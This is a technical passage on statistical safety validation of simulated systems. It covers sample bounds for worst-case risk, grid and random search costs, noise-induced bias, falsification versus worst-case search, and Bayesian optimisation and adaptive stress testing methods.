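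The result comes from control engineering. Engineers design a controller, such as an autopilot, from a mathematical model of the machine, but they know some of the model's coefficients only to within a range. They want the machine to stay stable for every combination of values in those ranges. Many problems of this kind are NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in a practical time as the problem grows. In *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, Tempo, Bai and Dabbene (1997) therefore treated the coefficients as random and worked out how many samples a probabilistic answer requires. In *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control*, Chen and Zhou (2008) credit the bound to them and to Khargonekar and Tikku, who found it independently.

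The newer bound requires far fewer samples than older methods. The Chernoff bound, a standard result, gives a number of samples that is enough to estimate any fixed probability to within ε. For an ε of one percentage point at 95% confidence, that number is 18,445. Bai, Tempo and Fu point out in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* that the newer bound improves on this when the tester only wants to estimate a maximum by random search.

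As with the mean, the number of parameters makes no difference, so 299 settings are enough whether the simulator has two parameters or 62. The guarantee also doesn't require r(ρ) to be smooth. Chen and Zhou show that the formula gives the smallest possible N when a random draw has zero probability of producing any particular risk value. If many settings share the same risk, the guarantee still holds, and the sample may do better than it requires. For instance, if 5% of settings have the highest risk, 59 draws have a 95% chance of including one of them, in which case the sampled maximum is the true worst-case risk.

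The "fraction of settings" depends on the distribution the tester draws from. Bai and colleagues note that the share of bad settings could be zero under one distribution and 100% under another. The share also differs between realistic distributions. In the face study, one network failed at 0.2% of settings drawn uniformly over the parameter ranges and at 2.3% of settings drawn from a normal distribution. Drawing uniformly measures how much of the parameter space the worse settings occupy, while drawing from the test distribution measures how often they will occur in use, provided that distribution matches deployment.

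### How common worse settings are, and how bad

Suppose two models have identical risks, never above 5%, on 99.9% of settings. On the remaining 0.1%, the first model has a risk of 6% and the second has a risk of 100%. In about 74% of tests with 299 random settings, no draw lands in that 0.1%, and the two models get the same results. The tester can correctly conclude for both that at most 1% of settings are worse than the sampled maximum. But if the sample includes settings with risks near 5%, its maximum is about one percentage point too low for the first model and about 95 points too low for the second.

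The guarantee is the same for these models because its proof uses only how the settings rank by risk, and raising the risk of the worst 0.1% from 6% to 100% leaves that ranking unchanged.

How much this matters depends on the application. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2023), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Nonlinear Safety-Critical Optimal Control*, apply the guarantee to the time a robot's controller takes to compute its next command. They time the controller in N random scenarios and use the longest time as a limit that most other scenarios will not exceed. If the robot can safely stop when a command arrives late, knowing that at most 1% of scenarios take longer may be enough. If a late command makes it fall over, the engineer also needs to know how late the command could be.

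In *Bounding Optimality Gaps for Non-Convex Optimization Problems*, Akella and Ames (2023) define the optimality gap as the distance between the best value in a sample and the true optimum. They acknowledge that sampling guarantees of this type don't limit this gap, even probabilistically. One of their examples is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of points. With ten points, they count 3,628,800 possible routes. The best of 5,000 random routes is in the top 0.1% with at least 99% confidence, but up to 3,628 routes could still be shorter.

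To bound the gap, they draw another random sample and compute how far each new setting's value is from the closest value in the first sample (or in a chosen part of it). The largest of these distances is their bound. In the ten-point example, about 11% of routes had a distance larger than the true gap, so 61 new routes were enough for a valid bound with 99.9% confidence.

They could compute that 11% only because the problem was small enough to solve completely. In practice the share is unknown, and they suggest assuming that it is at least 1% or some smaller value. The 1% assumption is false for the model with a risk of 100% on 0.1% of settings. Its ordinary settings differ from one another by at most five points, so only the rare settings could reveal a gap of 95 points, and they are ten times rarer than the assumption requires. The method probably works well when risk rises gradually towards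 its maximum. It can give false reassurance when a failure is isolated and severe, which is the case testers worry about most.

### What a guarantee on the value costs

A guarantee on the worst-case risk itself requires an assumption about how quickly risk can change between settings. Each of the d parameters is scaled to run from 0 to 1. We assume that if no parameter moves by more than h, the risk changes by at most L × h, where L is called a Lipschitz constant. From here on, ε is the allowed error in the worst-case risk.

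The tester can then use a grid:

1. Divide the range of each parameter into k equal parts, which divides the space of settings into kᵈ small cubes.
2. Run the simulator at the centre of every cube.
3. Take the largest risk found. Every setting is within 1/(2k) of some centre in each parameter, so the true maximum is at most L/(2k) higher.

To make L/(2k) equal to ε, the tester needs k = L/(2ε), which brings the number of runs to

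$$N=\left(\frac{L}{2\varepsilon}\right)^{d}$$

If k isn't a whole number, it is rounded up. With L = 1 and ε = 0.05, each parameter needs ten values. Two parameters take 100 runs, and the face simulator's 62 parameters take 10⁶². At a billion runs per second, that would take 10⁵³ seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

Choosing the settings more cleverly can't reduce this number in general. In his 2012 lecture *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, Nesterov proves this by imagining an opponent who makes up the risk function during the test. The opponent answers every run with zero. If the tester stops before making kᵈ runs, at least one cube contains no tested setting. The opponent can then declare that the risk rises to L/(2k) at the centre of that cube, which fits the earlier answers and respects the limit L. The tester can't rule this out, even if they chose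 each setting after seeing all the previous results, because those results were all zero.

L is the largest effect of moving all the parameters together. If the tester knows only that each parameter alone can change the risk by L, the changes can add up, so the guarantee takes at least as many runs and usually more.

The proof concerns the risk function that is hardest to search, and a real one may be much easier. If L were 0.1 in the face example, one run at the centre of the space would be within 0.05 of the maximum. But at L = 0.2, the same accuracy would take two values per parameter, or 2⁶² (4.6 × 10¹⁸) runs. Risk may also depend on only a few of the 62 parameters, and the search would be much smaller if the tester knew which ones. Guided search methods, covered below, are designed to exploit such structure, but they can't certify the maximum without assuming that the structure exists.

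Random sampling has the same problem. Suppose again that L = 1, and that the worst setting is at least 0.05 from every edge of the space. Every setting within 0.05 of it in each parameter has a risk within 0.05 of the maximum. These settings fill a box with sides of length 0.1, so a uniform draw lands in it with probability 0.1ᵈ. With two parameters, that probability is 1%, and 299 draws have a 95% chance of hitting the box at least once. With 62 parameters, the same chance requires about 3 × 10⁶² draws. In 62 dimensions, 299 draws still have a 95% chance of including one of the worst 1% of settings, but that 1% may now include settings with risks far below the maximum.

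Bai and colleagues also found that, of the smooth distributions they analyzed, uniform sampling needs the fewest draws to come within a given error of the maximum for every function with a given L. Even this number grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

Testers rarely know L. Estimating it from the steepest change between sampled settings doesn't help, because that estimate is also a sampled maximum and so gives only a lower bound on L. L can also be very large. Ruiz and colleagues warn that small steps in the simulator's parameters can change the loss sharply. If a deterministic simulator scores each run only as pass or fail, the risk jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the failure region, so no finite L exists.

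When parameters are continuous, no finite number of runs can guarantee the worst-case value without a limit on L or some similar assumption, because the risk could be 100% at a setting the tester hasn't tried. If the simulator has a finite list of settings, the tester can run them all. The tester can also extrapolate from the highest sampled values, which replaces the smoothness assumption with one about the shape of the tail, as the section on language-model agents explains. Finding some failure is easier than finding the worst one, because any setting in the failure region will do.

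### How noise inflates the largest value

When runs at the same setting give different results, the tester can only estimate r(ρ) by averaging a limited number of runs. The largest of these estimates can be far too high.

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 settings with 20 runs each, and the true risk is 5% at every setting. Each setting will produce one failure on average. The chance of five or more failures at a given setting is only 0.26%, but the chance that this happens in at least one of the 1,000 settings is 1 − 0.99743¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 92%. So the tester will very likely report a worst-case risk of 25% or more for a model whose risk is 5% everywhere.

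Each of the 1,000 estimates is unbiased, but picking the largest introduces bias because a setting can have the highest estimate because of noise as well as high risk. The sampled maximum is therefore no longer a lower bound on the worst-case risk. The tester has no reason to expect this upward bias to cancel the underestimate that comes from missing the worst setting.

The tester can fix this by making fresh runs at the selected setting and using only those runs to estimate its risk. The fresh runs were not used in the selection, so their average is unbiased. In the example, 1,000 fresh runs would give about 5%, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. Once the tester allows for sampling error, the result is also a valid lower bound on the worst-case risk again. If 50 of the 1,000 fresh runs fail, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the worst-case risk is at least about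 3.9%.

Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, build a similar precaution into the design of controllers. Their algorithm generates a candidate design, tests it under random conditions that must be newly drawn each time, and generates another if it fails. The tests become longer as the search continues because each new candidate is another chance for a bad design to pass by luck. If an engineer wants 95% confidence, over the whole series, that any design that passes will violate its requirements in at most 1% of conditions, one of the schedules they discuss requires the first candidate to pass 350 conditions without a violation and the tenth to pass 810. A tester who confirms several suspicious settings and reports the worst must make a similar allowance or test the final choice on one more fresh batch.

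Fresh runs correct the reported risk, but they don't help if the tester selected the wrong setting. Suppose one of the 1,000 settings in the example has a true risk of 20% and the rest stay at 5%. With 20 runs each, the bad setting has four failures on average, but a few of the other 999 will usually have five or more. If the tester breaks ties at random, they will select the bad setting in only about 23% of tests. With 200 runs each, they will select it more than 99% of the time, but this takes 200,000 runs in total instead of 20,000.

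Testing in two stages takes fewer runs. The tester makes 20 runs at every setting, keeps the settings with at least two failures, and makes 200 new runs at each of those. About 265 settings reach the second stage, so the two stages take roughly 73,000 runs in total, and the tester finds the bad setting in about 93% of tests. The tester then estimates the risk at the chosen setting from a new batch of runs, which avoids selection bias.

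When a new setting takes no more work than a repeat, the best way to estimate the mean from a fixed number of runs is to run each setting once. Noise from different settings averages out in a mean, but not in a maximum. With one pass-or-fail run at each of the 1,000 settings, about 50 would fail, all with an observed risk of 100%, and the tester couldn't tell the bad setting from the unlucky ones. Repeated runs help to distinguish them but leave fewer runs for new settings. With 20,000 runs, a tester can try 1,000 settings 20 times each or 100 settings 200 times each. At 95% confidence, up to 0.3% of all settings could be worse than the worst of the 1,000, compared with up to 3% for the 100. The larger sample is more likely to contain a very bad setting, but fewer runs per setting make that setting harder to recognise.

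## How does finding any failure differ from finding the worst one?

A tester who wants the worst-case risk has to solve

$$\max_{\rho\in C} r(\rho),$$

while a tester who only wants a failure has to

$$\text{return any }\rho\in C\ \text{ with }\ r(\rho)>T.$$

A search for any failure can stop at any setting in the failure region, while a search for the worst one has to find the maximum, which may occur at a single setting. Finding any failure often takes far fewer runs, but how many fewer depends on T and the shape of r(ρ). The two searches also produce different kinds of evidence.

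### Knowing when to stop

The search for a failure stops at the first setting whose risk exceeds T. If the simulator has no randomness, one run proves that the model fails there, and anyone with the simulator and the model can repeat it. The search for the worst failure has no similar stopping point, because a tester who tries the worst setting can't tell from that result that every other setting has lower risk. The exception is when the loss has an upper limit and some setting reaches it. For example, if the model fails every time at one setting, its risk there is 100%, and no other setting can be worse.

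In *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms*, Katz-Samuels and Jamieson (2019) separate finding a good option from proving that it is good. If m of n options are close enough to the best, random draws find one of them after about n/m tries. When half of the options qualify, that takes about two tries, however many options there are. Proving that the chosen option is close to the best requires at least one sample from every option, because an untested one might be much better. They tested this on 9,061 captions from a *New Yorker* contest, using real votes to set the chance that a simulated reader would find each one funny. A standard algorithm needed several million simulated votes to certify that its choice was within about 0.32 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their own algorithm found good captions with far fewer votes, but it does not certify its choices.

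A simulator with continuous parameters has infinitely many settings, so a proof needs an assumption such as the Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast risk can change. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, give the extreme case, a function with the same value everywhere. The first run finds its maximum, but certifying that value to within ε still takes a full grid of about (L/ε)ᵈ runs for d parameters. For other functions, they prove that the number of runs is nearly proportional to

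$$\int_{C}\frac{d\rho}{\big(\max r-r(\rho)+\varepsilon\big)^{d}} .$$

Settings with risks far below the maximum add little to this integral because one low result rules out a high risk nearby, but a flat function has no such settings.

Proving that no setting's risk exceeds T is also a claim about all settings, but it can take fewer runs than certifying the maximum. Suppose L = 1, T = 0.5 and every run returns a risk of 0.1. With two grid values per parameter, every setting is within 0.25 of a tested one in each parameter, so no risk can exceed 0.35. This takes 4 runs for two parameters and 1,024 for ten. Certifying the maximum to within 0.05 with the same kind of grid takes ten values per parameter, which means 100 runs for two parameters and ten billion for ten. The proof can use a coarser grid because 0.1 is well below T.

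### How long random search takes

Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn setting lands in the failure region. If the tester draws from the test distribution and each setting fully determines its run, p is also the failure probability. If the tester draws uniformly, p is the failure region's share of the parameter space.

Write W for the expected number of draws up to and including the first failure. The first draw always costs one run. With probability 1 − p it misses, and the tester then faces the same expected wait again, because random search doesn't learn from its misses. Therefore

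$$W=1+(1-p)\,W,\qquad\text{so}\qquad W=\frac{1}{p}.$$

A search takes 1/p draws on average, but individual searches vary widely. When p is small, about 37% of searches take more than 1/p draws, and a 95% chance of success requires about 3/p.

The same formula gives the wait for a setting within ε of the maximum, with p now the probability of landing in that smaller set. This wait is a best case, because a tester who doesn't know the maximum won't recognise such a setting.

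### A cone in two and ten dimensions

Suppose each of d parameters runs from 0 to 1. The risk r(ρ) is 1 at the centre of this unit cube, falls linearly with distance from the centre, and is zero from a distance of 0.5 outwards. With two parameters, its graph is a cone of height 1 and radius 0.5.

At a distance s from the centre, the risk is 1 − 2s. With T = 0.5, the failure region is a ball of radius 0.25, and the settings whose risk is within 0.05 of the maximum form a ball of radius 0.025. A ball of radius R has volume V_d Rᵈ, where V₂ = π and V₁₀ = π⁵/120, or about 2.55. In two dimensions, the failure region has an area of π × 0.25² = 0.196, so uniform random search needs about 1/0.196 ≈ 5 draws on average to hit it. The smaller ball has an area of 0.00196, so hitting it takes about 509 draws.

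| | 2 parameters | 10 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Expected draws to exceed T = 0.5 | 5 | 411,000 |
| Expected draws to come within 0.05 of the maximum | 509 | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Mean risk under uniform draws | 0.26 | 0.0002 |

One radius is ten times the other, so the waiting times differ by a factor of 10ᵈ, which is 100 in two dimensions and ten billion in ten. With ten dimensions and a thousand runs per second, the tester would expect to find a failure after about seven minutes and a setting close to the maximum after 130,000 years.

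The mean risk is V_d × 0.5ᵈ/(d + 1). It falls by a factor of more than 1,000 between the two columns, although the worst-case risk is 1 in both. The ball where risk is above zero fills 79% of the square but only 0.25% of the ten-dimensional cube.

The first failure that random search finds is usually mild. Its average risk is 0.67 in two dimensions but only 0.55 in ten, because most of the volume of a ten-dimensional ball is near its surface. A developer who takes 0.55 as the model's worst-case risk will underestimate it by almost half.

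The enormous ratio in ten dimensions also depends on the search being random. A search that can follow the slope needs about 400 random draws to land on the cone, and from there it can climb past T to the top in relatively few steps, so finding any failure and finding the worst one take it a similar number of runs on this function. On a function with many separate peaks, climbing the first peak it lands on finds a failure only if that peak rises above T, and may still miss the highest peak.

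### How the choice of T changes the answer

Raising T shrinks the failure region. For the cone, the expected number of random draws before the first failure is:

| T | 2 parameters | 10 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 1,150 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 411,000 |
| 0.9 | 127 | 4 × 10¹² |
| 0.95 | 509 | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1 or more | no failure exists | no failure exists |

At T = 0.95, finding a failure means coming within 0.05 of the maximum, so the advantage is gone. At T = 1 or more, there is no failure region, so the search runs until the tester gives up.

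A low T doesn't help much if the failure region is tiny. If the two-dimensional cone had a radius of 0.005 instead of 0.5, random search would need about 51,000 draws to exceed T = 0.5. Coming within 0.05 of the maximum would still take 100 times as many, but a tester limited to 1,000 runs would probably do neither. The distinction disappears when a deterministic simulator scores each run only as pass or fail, because every failing setting then has a risk of 1.

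*Lenient Regret and Good-Action Identification in Gaussian Process Bandits* (Cai, Gomes and Scarlett, 2021) studies searches that use a statistical model to choose each new point. Theory suggests that ordinary optimisers need many samples because they must locate the exact maximum or find a narrow bump in an otherwise flat function. In the paper's experiments, algorithms given the threshold T in advance often found a point above it sooner than standard optimisers did. The paper also proves that, for very smooth functions, the number of samples one algorithm takes at points more than Δ below the maximum has an upper limit that grows as 1/Δ², apart from logarithmic factors. If Δ is the gap between T and the maximum, halving that gap roughly quadruples the limit.

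Changing the threshold T can also reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose one has a risk of 0.3 at half of all settings, the other has a risk of 1 at 0.1% of settings, and both have zero risk elsewhere. With T = 0.2, random search finds a failure of the first model in two draws on average and one of the second in 1,000. With T = 0.5, only the second model has failures. The tester should therefore fix T before searching, so that the result can't influence the choice. In face verification, T is the model's own cut-off. In driving, someone has to decide how close a near miss must be to count. It helps to report both T and the risk at the failing setting, because a setting with a risk of 0.8 is a failure for every threshold below 0.8.

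### What an unsuccessful search proves

If N independent random draws produce no failure, the rule of three bounds p at 3/N with 95% confidence. An adaptive search gives no such bound because it uses earlier results to choose the next setting, so its misses aren't independent. Suppose the risk has a broad peak of height 0.4, while a separate region covering 10% of the space has risks above T = 0.5. A search that starts on the broad peak may make 10,000 runs near its top and never reach the failure region. The rule of three would then give p ≤ 0.03%, when the true value is 10%. A hundred independent draws would almost certainly have found a failure.

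Software testers face the same difficulty. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that the usual statistics assume independent tests from one fixed distribution, while a search-based tool is supposed to get better at finding faults as it runs. It suggests adapting corrections from ecology, where surveys are similarly biased because researchers concentrate on places where they have already found a species. *STADS* (2018) examined this bias in fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. The bias was greatest in the first 12 hours, when the tools were discovering many new paths through the program, and it shrank as discoveries slowed. The estimated chance of discovering something new was a useful indicator of the remaining risk. These results are encouraging for long campaigns, but a simulator test with a few hundred adaptive runs may end before the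 bias shrinks.

A tester can repeat the whole search from independent random starts. If 100 such searches find no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the chance that one more search will find one. This bound applies to that search method on that model, not to p. If the method is poor, the bound will be low even for a bad model.

A model may do well against a search because it has few bad inputs or because the search is bad at finding them. Uesato and colleagues define a model's "obscurity" to a search as the difference between its true worst-case risk and the risk measured by that search. The image classifiers whose accuracy collapsed under a stronger search had high obscurity to the searches in their original evaluations. Uesato and colleagues advise testers to ask whether the search would have detected bad inputs if the model had any. Testers can check this by running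 the search on a model with a known fault of the size that matters.

With further assumptions, even an adaptive search can support a claim of safety. If the tester knows L, a run with risk r rules out any failure within a distance of (T − r)/L from the tested setting, however the tester chose it. The claim then depends on how large the gaps between tested settings are. Corso and colleagues describe a measure of these gaps called dispersion, the radius of the largest ball that contains no tested setting, but say that it is hard to compute in many dimensions and can be too conservative.

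*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) replaces the known L with a statistical model. Its algorithm divides the space of settings into regions, runs the simulator at several settings in each, and fits a Gaussian process, which predicts the result at untested settings with a margin of error. If the whole margin falls on one side of the failure threshold, the algorithm provisionally labels the region as safe or failing. Otherwise it may split the region and test further. Finally, it estimates the probability that failures exist and the share of the space they occupy. Pedrielli and colleagues tried it on standard mathematical functions and a simulated F-16 fighter. A tester who finds no failures can still report these estimates, but they depend on the fitted model, which could miss a narrow spike between tested settings.

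### One bad run or a bad average

The threshold T can apply to the loss on one run or to the expected loss at a simulator setting. Ruiz and colleagues define their problem by expected loss, but their algorithm stops as soon as the loss on a single run exceeds T. The two rules are equivalent for their face renderer because a setting completely determines the images.

In a simulator with randomness, the result of a search can depend on whether failure means a single run with a loss above the threshold T or a setting whose expected loss is above T. Suppose a car crashes in 1% of runs at every setting, the loss is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and T is 0.5. If one bad run is enough, random search stops after 100 runs on average. If the expected loss must exceed T, the search never succeeds, because the expected loss is 0.01 at every setting.

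The single crash is a real failure, and a developer can replay it if the simulator saved the random numbers it used. But the setting where it happened is no worse than the others, so it would be wrong to call that setting especially dangerous. Judging how dangerous a setting is requires repeated runs.

In *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018) work out how many noisy runs such claims require. They ask whether the lowest average among several options is below a threshold, but the results also apply to whether the highest is above one. If one option is past the threshold, the ideal tester samples only that option, but if none is, the tester has to sample them all, most often those closest to the threshold.

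Suppose a tester has 1,000 settings and wants to know, with 95% confidence, whether any has a failure rate above 10%. If one setting has a true failure rate of 20%, the formula from Kaufmann and colleagues gives a minimum of about 60 runs, all at that setting. If all 1,000 have a failure rate of 5%, the minimum is about 159,000. The figure of 60 assumes that the tester knows where to look, and they prove that without this knowledge every setting needs some runs. Their algorithm, Murphy Sampling, chooses each run as if some setting exceeded the threshold, even when none does. As the required confidence rises, the algorithm approaches the minimum in both cases.

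### The three validation tasks

Corso and colleagues divide safety validation into falsification, most-likely failure analysis and failure probability estimation. Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, in *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook on testing autonomous systems, likewise treat falsification and failure probability estimation as separate techniques. Finding the worst-case risk isn't one of Corso and colleagues' three tasks. The table adds it for comparison, with d(ρ) for the probability of a setting under the test distribution:

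| Task | What the tester looks for | Uses T | Uses the test distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | any ρ with r(ρ) > T | yes | no |
| Most-likely failure | the largest d(ρ) among settings with r(ρ) > T | yes | yes |
| Failure probability | the chance that a random run fails | yes | yes |
| Worst-case risk | the largest r(ρ) | no | no |

Falsification often uses the same method as worst-case search. The tester defines a score for how close a run came to failure, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft, and uses an optimiser to search for runs closer to failure. The search stops when a score passes the failure threshold, although continuing could find a worse failure.

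The cone shows how the most likely failure differs from the worst one. Suppose the test distribution is densest at (0, 0.5), the middle of the square's left edge, and thins out evenly with distance. The most likely failure is just inside the nearest edge of the failure region, close to (0.25, 0.5), where the risk is barely above 0.5. The worst failure is at (0.5, 0.5), where the risk is 1.

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* that estimating the failure probability also gives the tester a falsifying example and the most likely failure found, because the estimate requires a collection of failures. They applied their method to a neural network that detects runways in camera images, varying the aircraft's angle of approach and its distance from the runway. The method depends on finding failures,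 and those it finds may not include the most severe one.

### Debugging and certification

For debugging, the case for accepting any failure is strong. A developer can replay a failure, look for its cause and test a repair even if it isn't the worst or most likely one. Pedrielli and colleagues argue that a user will want to know about a failing input regardless of how bad the failure is. Stopping at the first failure also leaves simulator time for retesting after the repair.

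Searching for any failure works less well when failures are plentiful. A developer with 200 failing settings and time to fix ten needs to know which matter most. Suppose a minor scrape happens once in 1,000 trips and causes 1 unit of harm, while a fatal crash happens once in a million trips and causes 10,000. The crash contributes ten times as much expected harm, but a search that stops at the first failure will probably find the scrape.

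Finding one failure is often not enough to decide whether to certify a system. Corso and colleagues say that many autonomous systems can't be built to always satisfy a safety property, so a determined search will find some failure in acceptable systems as well as bad ones. An assessor then needs to know how often the system fails and how severe the failures are. Finding no failure isn't enough either. Pedrielli and colleagues say a major reason falsification isn't used in certification is that an unsuccessful search provides no guarantee. Moss and colleagues weight failures by how likely they are in operation, and they report that their runway work was supplementing the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

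Some certification depends on the worst case. Bachoc and colleagues give an example from nuclear engineering, where a computer model calculates a nuclear system's multiplication factor. A higher factor means a greater hazard, and safety authorities may require proof of the highest value it can reach, however unlikely the conditions. A run that exceeds a claimed limit can refute it, but supporting the limit requires a bound that covers every allowed setting, including those nobody has run.

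## Which search methods find failures with fewer simulator runs?

Random search takes 1/p draws on average to find a failure because it doesn't use the runs that pass to choose the next setting. A guided search does, which can save a lot of simulator time, but only if passing runs help predict where the failures are.

### Scores that guide a search

Suppose a simulated car comes within 8, 5 and 2 metres of a pedestrian in three runs. A pass-or-fail test records all three as passes. The distances show that the third run came closest to a collision, so the tester can try similar settings next. Corso and colleagues describe miss distance, the smallest distance between two objects during a run, as a common score for testing collision avoidance.

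On the ten-parameter cone, a search that can follow the slope reaches a failure after roughly 400 draws and a short climb. If the simulator returns only whether the risk exceeds 0.5, there is no slope to follow, and the search needs about 411,000 draws, as many as random search.

Rules that involve several quantities need a more general score. Engineers can write such a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time, and then compute its robustness, which measures how far a run was from breaking the rule. For example, a rule may require that two aircraft never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. With h_t and v_t for the two separations at time t, the robustness of a run is

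$$\min_t\;\max\big(h_t-500,\;v_t-100\big).$$

A negative value means the aircraft broke the rule. The units can distort this score. If the aircraft are 900 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet vertically, the two margins are 400 and 200 feet, so the score is 400 and bringing the aircraft closer vertically doesn't change it. Dividing each margin by its limit gives 0.8 and 2, so the vertical separation determines the score. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large values can dominate the robustness, and that rescaling requires the tester to know each variable's range. They also describe a method that scores each variable separately and chooses during the search which one to reduce.

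A badly chosen score can also lead the search away from serious failures. A car that brakes gently and stops 20 centimetres from a pedestrian has a smaller miss distance than one that passes a metre away at full speed, although the second is probably closer to a fatal accident. A search that minimises miss distance may use most of its runs on gentle stops.

### Bayesian optimisation

When each run takes a minute or more, it makes sense to spend some computing time choosing the next one. Bayesian optimisation chooses it using a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts r(ρ) from the runs so far and is very quick to evaluate. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted risk μ(ρ) and a standard deviation s(ρ) for every setting ρ.

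1. Run the simulator at a few settings spread over the allowed set C.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to the results. Near a tested setting the prediction is close to the result there and s is small. Far from all tested settings, s is large.
3. Apply a selection rule, also known as an acquisition function, to the untested settings and pick the one with the highest value.
4. Run the simulator at that setting, add the result to the data and return to step 2, until a run exceeds T or the budget is used up.

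The selection rule depends on what the tester wants to find. To search for the maximum, a common rule is to pick the setting with the largest upper confidence bound,

$$\mu(\rho)+\lambda\,s(\rho).$$

A setting can have a high value because its predicted risk is high or because the prediction is very uncertain. A larger λ makes the search explore more.

A tester may instead want to know which settings have a risk above T. Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, treat this as a problem of its own, in which the aim is to divide the space accurately at the threshold. As Part-X does for regions, the tester can provisionally label a setting as failing or safe when its whole range μ ± λs lies on one side of T. The remaining settings are unclassified. A simple rule picks the one whose range extends furthest beyond T on both sides, which means the largest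 value of

$$\min\big(\mu+\lambda s-T,\;\;T-\mu+\lambda s\big).$$

With T = 0.5 and λ = 2, the two rules can choose different settings:

| Setting | Predicted risk μ | Standard deviation s | Range | Value for the maximum | Value for the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.25 to 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

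The search for the maximum runs A next. The search for the boundary runs B, because A is already labelled as failing and another run there would barely change the boundary. A tester who wants any failure should run A.

The two tasks are similar enough for one algorithm to handle both. *Truncated Variance Reduction*, by Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues, chooses runs that reduce uncertainty over a shrinking set of settings. For optimisation, the set contains every setting that could still be the maximum, and for level sets it contains every setting not yet classified as above or below the threshold. Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) pick the run expected to identify the largest volume of settings above the threshold, which suits a tester who wants to map the failures.

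Gaussian processes work best with few parameters and few runs. The time to fit one grows with the cube of the number of runs, so twice as many runs take eight times as long. Corso and colleagues suggest reducing the problem by fitting separate local models in promising regions or by searching a randomly chosen space with fewer dimensions. They note that evolutionary algorithms can be effective when the input space is very large, but aren't guaranteed to converge. These algorithms keep a population of settings, combine the most dangerous ones and change them at random.

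### One surrogate for three tasks

Moss and colleagues' Bayesian Safety Validation uses a single surrogate for all three validation tasks and can work with pass-or-fail results alone. The surrogate assumes that neighbouring settings usually give similar results. The method can therefore search for more failures near a failed run, but it can only explore until it finds the first failure.

Each round makes three runs, one for each of these selection rules:

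- Exploration picks the setting where the surrogate is most uncertain.
- Boundary refinement looks for settings where the predicted chance of failure, f̂, is close to 50%. It uses the quantity f̂(1 − f̂), which is largest at that point, and adds a small bonus for uncertainty.
- Failure sampling draws a setting at random from the predicted failure region, in proportion to its probability under the test distribution.

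The first two rules also give more weight to settings that are likely under the test distribution, but this extra weight shrinks over the rounds. Early runs therefore concentrate on conditions the system will often meet, and later runs cover the rest of the space.

In tests of the runway detector, the angle of approach ranged from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. Angles near 3 degrees and short distances were more likely under the test distribution. In 999 runs, the method found 571 images in which the detector missed the runway, spread over several separate regions. It estimated the failure probability at 0.58%, and at that rate 999 random draws from the test distribution would produce about six failures. The estimate settled after just over 400 runs.

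The method computes this probability by applying the finished surrogate to a grid of 250,000 settings and adding up the test-distribution weights of those the surrogate predicts will fail. The simulator never runs most of these settings, so any error in the surrogate carries over into the estimate, and a finer grid won't remove it. Moss and colleagues had no reference value for the runway detector, but they had exact answers for three artificial problems with two parameters each. After 999 runs, the errors in the method's estimates for these problems were 0.7%, 0.7% and 0.1%. When they fitted the same surrogate to evenly spread or random settings instead, the errors were between 17% and 58% on the first two problems and between 0.3% and 10% on the third.

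Failures were easy to find in these problems. About 34% of uniformly drawn settings failed in the first problem, and between 5% and 6% failed in the other two. Failures in the first problem were rare only under the test distribution. The results are good evidence that the method can measure failure regions accurately in two dimensions, but they don't show whether it could find a tiny region when there are dozens of parameters.

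### Adaptive stress testing

For a system that acts over time, a setting can include a sequence of disturbances, such as gusts of wind or the actions of other drivers. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of time steps. If another car can do one of seven things at each of 30 time steps, there are about 2 × 10²⁵ sequences. Adaptive stress testing builds the sequence one step at a time using reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward.

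Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that in many fields a search can almost always find some failure. For instance, an oncoming car can swerve into the test car's lane too late for any driver to avoid a collision. Such a crash gives developers little to fix, so they need to know which failures could happen under more ordinary conditions.

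*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the loop between the search algorithm and the simulator:

1. The search algorithm chooses a disturbance for the next time step.
2. The simulator applies it and lets the system under test respond.
3. The simulator returns the probability of that disturbance and reports whether the system has failed.
4. The algorithm receives a reward based on both and uses it to improve its later choices.

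The usual reward adds the logarithm of the disturbance's probability at each step. The sum is the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so among sequences that end in failure, the most likely one has the highest total. A run that ends without a failure receives a penalty. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), the standard penalty is the miss distance, so the algorithm can learn from near misses too. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) uses a constant penalty, with an optional term that ranks the runs that didn't fail.

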